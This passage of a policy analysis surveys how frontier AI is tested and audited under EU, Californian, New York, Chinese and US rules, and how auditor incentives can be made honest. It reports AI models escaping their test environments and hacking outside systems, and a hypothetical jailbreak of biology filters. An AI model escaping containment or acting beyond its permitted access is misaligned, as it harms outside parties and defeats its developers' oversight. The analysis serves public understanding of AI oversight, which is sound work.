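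Another argument is that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Claude models were acting on real systems. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic had meant to run a simulation. It would be odd if a company escaped the law because it had failed to contain a test, but the definition seems to have been written for planned trials.

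People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That may be the Commission's most promising approach, because it concerns how the company manages risk in general. The exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover a test of a model already on sale in Europe.

The Commission has already applied the Act to one testing incident, at least in part. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI never submitted a required report about a May incident in which the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the Act required that report, it must apply to some of what happens during testing, though a court may still disagree.

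Even a successful case might not prevent the next accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer threatened with market restrictions can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer solves the safety problem.

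### California and New York require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

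A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that wrote "no third party was involved" would probably satisfy that last requirement. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside assessment.

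SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though a company with billions in revenue would probably lose more from the damage to its reputation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because it gives officials no right to test a model themselves.

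In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53. OpenAI responded to the complaint by calling its own framework ambiguous. A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to write vague ones, but it also gives outsiders a new legal basis for complaints.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A July 2025 draft of SB 53, a later California bill, would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

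New York followed a similar course. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required an annual independent audit, but legislators dropped that requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. The bill they passed still banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

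New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York also sets up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and fines under the law can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, no American state required frontier developers to hire an outside safety auditor. A Michigan bill introduced in June 2025 proposed annual audits. Congress has considered overriding state AI laws.

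Auditors still had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026, so if audits had been compulsory that year, companies might have paid for a certificate that meant little. That was a reasonable argument against requiring audits in 2026, but it is weaker against the audits California planned for 2030. A fixed date several years away would have given auditors a reason to develop methods and hire staff, which they may be slow to do while audits remain optional.

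### China checks mainly what a chatbot says

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires developers to satisfy the state before they launch a service. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, that includes almost any public chatbot. The measures don't apply to companies that develop generative AI or use it internally without offering it to the public in mainland China.

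The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It sends the results to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Local and national officials then review the application and can question the model themselves. After launch, regulators can demand explanations of the training data and algorithms and order a company to correct or suspend its service.

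A technical document from February 2024 set out the tests in detail, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document listed 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Companies needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions had to be acceptable.

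A separate test measured refusals. The company sampled at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. It could refuse no more than 5% of the questions from another bank, which were harmless. The second limit is sensible, because without it a chatbot that refused everything would pass.

These thresholds may be adequate for offensive or politically forbidden answers, where one failure does limited damage. They would be far too lenient for biological weapons. At a 5% failure rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting dangerous help.

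The tests also examine the finished service, with its refusals and filters in place. Testers don't remove those safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do, so the tests can't show how dangerous a stolen copy would be. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that escapes its developer's control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is voluntary.

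The Chinese system shows that a government can review chatbots before launch without stopping the industry. It is less clear that the same approach would work for catastrophic risks, because a large set of questions with known acceptable answers is quick to run, while properly testing whether a model can help with weapons may take weeks and need scarce experts.

### A launch on January 29

Suppose an American company plans to release its most capable model yet on January 29, 2027, in Europe and the United States. The company has signed the European Code, earns more than $500 million a year, and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the model. It wants to claim that its safeguards will stop a novice from getting useful help with a biological weapon.

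To release the model in Europe, the company must run its own evaluations and prepare a Model Report. The new model is better at biology than its predecessor, so the company probably can't use the exception for similarly safe models and would need qualified outsiders to test the biological risk. It also needs outside tests for cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, except for any risk where an exception applies.

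For the evaluators to get the suggested 20 business days, they must start by December 31. They would then finish the day before launch, leaving the company no time to fix anything they found. If the company still has no evaluator and wants to find one through a 20-day public call, it should have opened the call by December 2. A company that starts looking now will have to postpone the launch, shorten the tests, or argue that its search was early enough for the exception.

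If the outside testers then find a jailbreak that defeats the biology filters, the Code doesn't give them a veto over the release. The company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify its decision to the AI Office, which can intervene if it disagrees. If the company had not signed the Code, it would still have to test the model, but it could argue that its own staff were capable of doing so.

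California requires the company to have a published framework and to release its risk summary by January 29. New York will require the same under the RAISE Act, which will have been in force for four weeks by then. Both states require the company to disclose what part outsiders played, but neither requires it to involve them.

Before releasing the model to the public in mainland China, the company would have to complete the filing required there. Its chatbot might pass every content test without anyone measuring how much information about pathogens the model can provide.

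The company could also avoid the European requirement by launching only in the United States at first. Neither California's law nor New York's would require it to let an outsider test any part of its claim about biological weapons.

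## What does the US federal government check, and what have companies promised it?

Federal law would not require an outside test of that claim either. US agencies test some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report their safety test results. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration has since relied mainly on voluntary arrangements.

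### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main civilian tester of advanced AI. Like the rest of NIST, it is not a regulator, so it can't demand a model, fine a developer or delay a launch. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. It took its present name and a stronger focus on national security in June 2025, and signed further testing agreements with developers in May 2026.

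Under such an agreement, the developer supplies a model, government staff test it for dangers such as cyberattacks, and the developer decides what to do about the results. This can work well when the fault is clear and quick to fix, like the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI repaired within a day. The outcome is less clear if CAISI finds a problem that the developer can fix only by postponing a profitable launch.

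Unlike private testers, government testers can draw on classified knowledge of how hostile states attack networks or build weapons, but they may be unable to publish much of what they find. A customer who reads that CAISI tested a model learns little from that alone, since the test could have covered an early version or ended in a warning.

### The June order and its secret threshold

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21, but canceled the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony on June 2.

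The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the shorter period as a concession to industry.

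Early access for infrastructure operators makes sense if the main worry is hacking. A power company that gets a model a month before criminals do can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its systems. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary of the order, also lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified benchmarks for AI models. The order seems much less useful for checking a claim about biological weapons, because nothing a hospital or a water company can repair in a month would make a pathogen less dangerous.

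The review applies to "covered frontier models", and the thresholds for coverage are classified. If a developer releases a model and nobody mentions a government review, the public can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold, the model passed an unannounced review, or the developer declined to take part.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed threshold for cyberattacks could reveal to an adversary what the government considers hard to defend against, and developers could train their models on published test questions. But a government can keep its questions secret and still describe its threshold in general terms, as the companies do in their safety frameworks.

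The administration also did not publish its framework for the reviews. In September a coalition asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories argued that Congress needed the framework to write rules for frontier AI into law, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews these models. The second argument applies whether or not one supports regulation, since officials who can quietly ask a company to hold back a model could do so for bad reasons as well as good ones.

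The government can also compel companies to act. Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer a model for review. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety check, because they restrict who may receive a technology, and American customers can misuse a model too.

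### What the six companies signed

On September 29, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the accord is not limited to future systems smarter than people. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign the accord.

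The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. It sets out four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. It gives no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

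| Layer | What each company promised | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | December 31, 2026 | The team's size and powers |
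| External auditor or evaluator | Get an independent assessment of whether the controls work as intended | Hire by December 31, 2026 | The auditor's qualifications, standard and access, the finishing date, and publication |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

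The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, both sets of auditors and the staff who run the controls report to a committee of directors, so executives would find it harder to suppress a warning. How much harder depends on the directors. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg can choose them because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

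In the third layer, the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor who confirms that it stops 90% can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though a persistent user would soon get past it. As worded, the accord does not require anyone outside the company to judge whether 90% was an acceptable target.

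### An auditor by New Year's Eve

Companies must hire an auditor by December 31 but do not need to have minimum standards for their controls until a month later. In January, an auditor may therefore have little to measure a company against except the plan it has just announced. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the end of January, but most will probably not have a finished audit by then.

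The hiring deadline is also tight for a company that hadn't begun looking for an auditor. There are 19 working days between the meeting and the end of the year, one fewer than the European Code suggests for a public call for evaluators. But the companies have known since September that they would need an auditor, and several already work with METR or other evaluators.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 and still have no finished audit a year later. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most limited kind of company-wide audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so a mid-2027 deadline would have been realistic.

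The more serious gap is that the pledge doesn't specify how much access an auditor needs. An auditor could fulfill it by reading policy documents and interviewing a manager, or by spending six months with the logs, the models without their safeguards, and the staff. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments that differ vastly in rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord's wording supports the criticism.

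The accord also doesn't require the companies to publish anything. If an auditor reports that a filter is faulty, the board committee learns of it, but customers and the government may not. There is no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

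Some of these gaps may close. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The task force also gained a formal structure when it adopted its charter in October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chair, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, is one of the vice chairs. Officials can follow up in January on any dates they set in December.

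### What Congress has proposed

On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would have required developers to give access to new models 45 days before release. Warner had tried to pass it without a recorded vote, which any one senator can prevent, so Cruz's objection is weak evidence of how many senators support the idea.

For the launch imagined earlier, on January 29, 2027, the proposed periods of access would work out as follows.

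| Access before release | Where the figure comes from | First day of access | Working days before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | June executive order (voluntary) | December 30 | 20 |
| 45 days | Warner's bill (compulsory) | December 15 | 30 |
| 90 days | Earlier drafts of the June order | October 31 | 59 |

Thirty days barely covers the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, and leaves no time to fix any problems found. Warner's bill would allow two more weeks, about twice as long as OpenAI took to send SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra.

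The case against a compulsory wait is that it would delay every release, even of harmless models, while foreign competitors carry on. It would also require developers to have a nearly finished model six weeks before launch. Companies often change their models until the last moment, so testers may end up checking a version that nobody will use. Cruz has argued for regulating AI as lightly as Washington regulated the early internet. In 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules.

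A 45-day delay seems more serious for AI developers, who release new models every couple of months, than it would for makers of drugs or aircraft. But much of that time could overlap with the developer's own testing, so the release would be held up by less than 45 days if the government got the model at the same time as the company's own testers.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as their code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million.

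| | June order | Accord | Warner's bill | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or company? | Government, and some infrastructure operators | An auditor the company hires | Whoever receives the compulsory access | Department of Energy |
| Compulsory? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it happen before release? | Yes, if the developer takes part | No | Yes | Yes |

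The Energy Department is a plausible choice because it runs the national laboratories that look after American nuclear weapons and has experience with secrets and large computers. But a department that held the weights of every leading model would be an attractive target for spies. Warner's approach to access is easier to defend on this point because testers can learn a great deal about a model without having a copy of it.

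Other senators want to rely on legal liability instead of checking models in advance. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, members of both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which test matters, but it works badly for a catastrophe because a verdict comes too late for the victims.

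Neither these bills nor the FRONTIER Act, another proposal for frontier developers, had become law by early December. Any that haven't passed when the Congress elected in November convenes on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A binding law is therefore unlikely before then unless he accepts it, which he might do if it mostly repeated the accord.

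### What the Federal Trade Commission can do afterwards

Without a law on AI testing, federal enforcement depends on older rules about honesty in business. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun in the summer, of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

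The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

The FTC has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. Under this rule, a developer that says "our filters stop 99% of dangerous requests" without having measured it could be in violation even if the figure later turns out to be right. The FTC can also demand the test records, which customers and most outside evaluators can't.

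Vaguer claims are legally safer for the developer. "We believe the risk is very low" is an opinion, and the FTC would have to show that the company had no good grounds for it. The law also protects consumers, but most victims of a biological attack would never have used the product. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework may not care whether it could help a terrorist, so the FTC might struggle to prove that a false statement about that risk affected the purchase. Its case would be easier if the statement was about privacy, or if a business bought an AI agent because the developer had said it would stay within its permissions.

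These rules could give the accord some legal force. The FTC has repeatedly brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. If one of the six signatories told customers that an independent auditor had assessed its controls when none had, it could face a similar case. But it would be hard to accuse a company of deception for failing to hold a meeting that it only "aims" to hold.

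The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often obtains an order, which may last 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed to outside assessments of its privacy program every two years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The outside assessments were disappointing. PwC, the accounting firm that did them, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that an app developer had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An FTC order could require AI companies to have auditors, but it would need to be much more specific than the accord about what the auditors must examine.

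### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

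To sue under California's main law of this kind, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to spend resources responding to the practice. The nonprofits still have to connect that loss to a danger that has mostly not materialized yet. The law allows a judge to order a company to stop, but the judge might well hesitate to decide which models count as too advanced, or to supervise the research of five companies.

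If the court does not dismiss the suit early on, the plaintiffs could ask for internal test results and question executives under oath, though the court might keep much of this confidential.

It may also discourage companies from disclosing the dangers of their technology. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors and everyone else need to hear such warnings, but if they become the best evidence against a company, its lawyers will advise it to be less candid.

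### Self-regulation or binding rules

The administration bases its argument for self-regulation partly on China and partly on who is best placed to judge. Trump regards the accord as proof that a divided industry can govern itself. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed to commercial interest, saying "Safety is how trust is earned."

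Voluntary commitments have some advantages over legislation. The companies agreed to all four layers in one day, while Congress has been discussing AI bills for years. They also understand their systems better than legislators do, and can change a voluntary practice as soon as they find a better one. A law passed in 2023 might have locked in that year's tests, many of which are no longer adequate for newer models.

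Critics reply that companies will write lenient rules for themselves. A week after the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai is less opposed to voluntary oversight but wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reports that state what the auditors left out. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

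The developers' own frameworks support the critics on one important point, because Anthropic and OpenAI both make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. This amounts to saying that being much more careful than the others would put them at too great a disadvantage. The voluntary accord doesn't solve that problem, because any signatory can do less than the rest, and Amazon, Microsoft and every foreign developer are outside it.

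The worry that legislators would choose the wrong tests is a stronger objection to detailed safety standards than to compulsory access to models. A law could require developers to hand over a model some weeks before release, with safeguards that can be removed, and let the testers choose the tests. Testers could then change the tests as quickly as the models change.

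## Who should pay the auditors, and who should check them?

Even with full access to a model, an auditor may hesitate to criticize the company that pays it. Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor and can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the report.

### The price of a harsh report

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's biology filters are weak. It can disclose this or write a falsely reassuring report. If it cares only about money, it will tell the truth when *p* × *L* > *F*, where *p* is the chance that someone exposes the false report, *L* is what the auditor would lose if exposed, and *F* is the business it would lose by being honest. *L* includes fines, damages, other clients and a professional license. *F* includes future audit fees and any consulting work for the same client. Even an evaluator that charges nothing has something to lose,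 because the developer can refuse it access to the next model.

Suppose an honest report would cost the auditor $6 million in future business, and being caught lying would cost it $30 million. Honesty then pays only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. At 10%, lying has an expected cost of $3 million, half the cost of telling the truth. To make honesty pay, a reformer could raise the loss from being caught above $60 million, cut the business at stake below $3 million, or raise the chance of being caught above 20%.

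Depending on one client is especially risky because it weakens an auditor's incentive to report honestly. Suppose a dishonest report would destroy the firm if exposed, and an honest one would lose the client for good. Honesty is then in the firm's financial interest only if the chance of exposure is higher than the client's share of its business. That threshold is 10% for a firm with ten equal clients and 50% for a firm with two. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% from each. Auditors could stay under the limit by taking on other work, or AI might need a higher limit.

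The formula leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest when they would gain from lying, and self-deception, which can affect auditors as well as developers. AI audits produce many unclear results, and a generous reading of them is hard to disprove later, so the chance of exposure may often be low.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had needed a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

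Auditors needed certification, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had never taken.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules.

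| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool, at an average of 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor's work? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the measurements without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

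The colleges also measured pollution at some plants audited under the usual rules, to check the auditors' honesty. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, which satisfied the client without looking suspiciously good, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that band.

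Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so the rest had less reason to fear an honest report.

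Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would still attract work.

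### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe every market for third-party audits has the same basic conflict of interest. The same audit firms changed their behavior when the rules changed, so AI auditors probably would too.

Repeating a measurement is in some ways easier for AI than for factory emissions, which vary from week to week, because a saved model's weights don't change. A second team could rerun the auditor's virology test on the same version and compare the scores. It would be much harder to check whether the auditor was right to find a safety case convincing. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, which could happen without either being dishonest. A bonus for accuracy would reward the parts of an audit that have a measurable answer, and might lead auditors to neglect the rest.

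Random assignment is also harder in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and not many more evaluators. The experiment had hundreds of plants and, in its first year, 42 auditing firms. An auditor needs months to understand an AI company, whereas the pollution auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

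The experiment's finding that factories became cleaner is weaker evidence for AI than its finding that audit reports became more honest. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants. American officials have no comparable routine power over AI developers, so a developer could receive an honest, damning report and change nothing.

### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

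Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron was paying Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a harsh audit could have lost Andersen about twice the audit fee. Andersen was also auditing some work it had helped design. Early in 2001, its senior staff discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept the client.

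A 10% limit on income from one client would not have prevented Arthur Andersen's audit failure at Enron. The $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston office and the partners who ran the account. They had the most to gain from keeping Enron happy, yet when the scandal brought Andersen down in 2002, most of the people who lost their jobs had never worked on Enron. An independence rule for AI auditors should therefore cover the pay and career prospects of the people who sign the report, as well as the firm's total income.

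Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It banned auditors from doing many kinds of consulting for their audit clients, required a committee of the client's board to choose the auditor, and made lead audit partners rotate after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the securities regulator had spoken in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

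Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold probably did not exist. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as cases in which auditors depended too much on large clients. Dependence explains Enron better, because Wirecard's auditor, EY, is one of the world's four largest accounting firms and could have survived losing a single client. Wirecard is more useful as a lesson about evidence, because EY reportedly relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether the money was there. An auditor of an AI developer would make the same mistake by reading only the test records that the developer had selected.

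In 2021 Germany made listed companies change auditing firms after ten years, tightened the limits on auditors' consulting work and raised their liability. Its audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on certain new clients, including listed companies, for two years. The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size, but the ban probably hurt its business.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company certify itself. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had handed much of its certification work to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees representing the FAA felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety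 concerns.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements didn't know about the change. In 2020 Congress limited manufacturers' power to certify their own safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

An AI company's internal safety team is in much the same position as those Boeing employees. Its members may be competent and brave, but the company they are supposed to restrain controls their promotions. The FAA's mistake also shows that an outside checker needs enough expertise of its own to know which parts of the work it can't safely delegate.

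### Who pays, and who picks?

Developers could pay into a shared pool that an independent body uses to hire auditors, so that no developer pays its own auditor directly. If six companies each contributed $5 million a year, they would raise $30 million, a large budget for auditors that the companies could easily afford. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, regulators and business customers as possible funders. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is so little evidence, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

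A pool helps only if the developers don't control it, and even then it removes only part of the auditor's incentive to please them. METR, for example, is funded mostly by donations but still needs developers to give it access, so rules on payment work best alongside a legal right of access.

Assigning auditors would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. If one of five qualified auditors is lenient, a developer that can choose will probably find it, while random assignment would give the developer that auditor one time in five. Developers still need some right to object, for instance if an auditor has poor security or ties to a competitor. A fixed term of perhaps three years would give the auditor time to learn the company. If the auditor couldn't then be reappointed, it would have little to gain from a lenient final report.

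The people doing the audit may still hope for a job at the developer, which could be worth more than years of their salary. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and developers. Sarbanes–Oxley imposed a one-year wait before members of an audit team could take certain top jobs at the client.

Shares create a similar conflict. Many AI experts own shares in a company they used to work for. If someone with $3 million in shares finds a fault that would lower their value by 5%, publishing it costs that person $150,000. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so selling them first isn't always an option. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit, make everyone else on the team disclose theirs, and give recent employees only narrow technical tasks. This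 seems a reasonable compromise for a field with so few experts, although a lead auditor could end up signing off on the judgments of a subcontractor who has a conflict of interest.

### Licenses and inspections

Accreditation means an outside body certifies an auditor's competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra qualifications for subjects such as biosecurity. Desai, the head of the assessment firm, also wants independent reviewers to check auditors' work. In one commercial step in this direction, the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI insurance company, have announced a combined service that retests AI agents every quarter.

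The Gujarat case is a reason not to expect too much from accreditation alone. Auditors there already had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but it does much less to make competent auditors report what they find when they have a reason not to.

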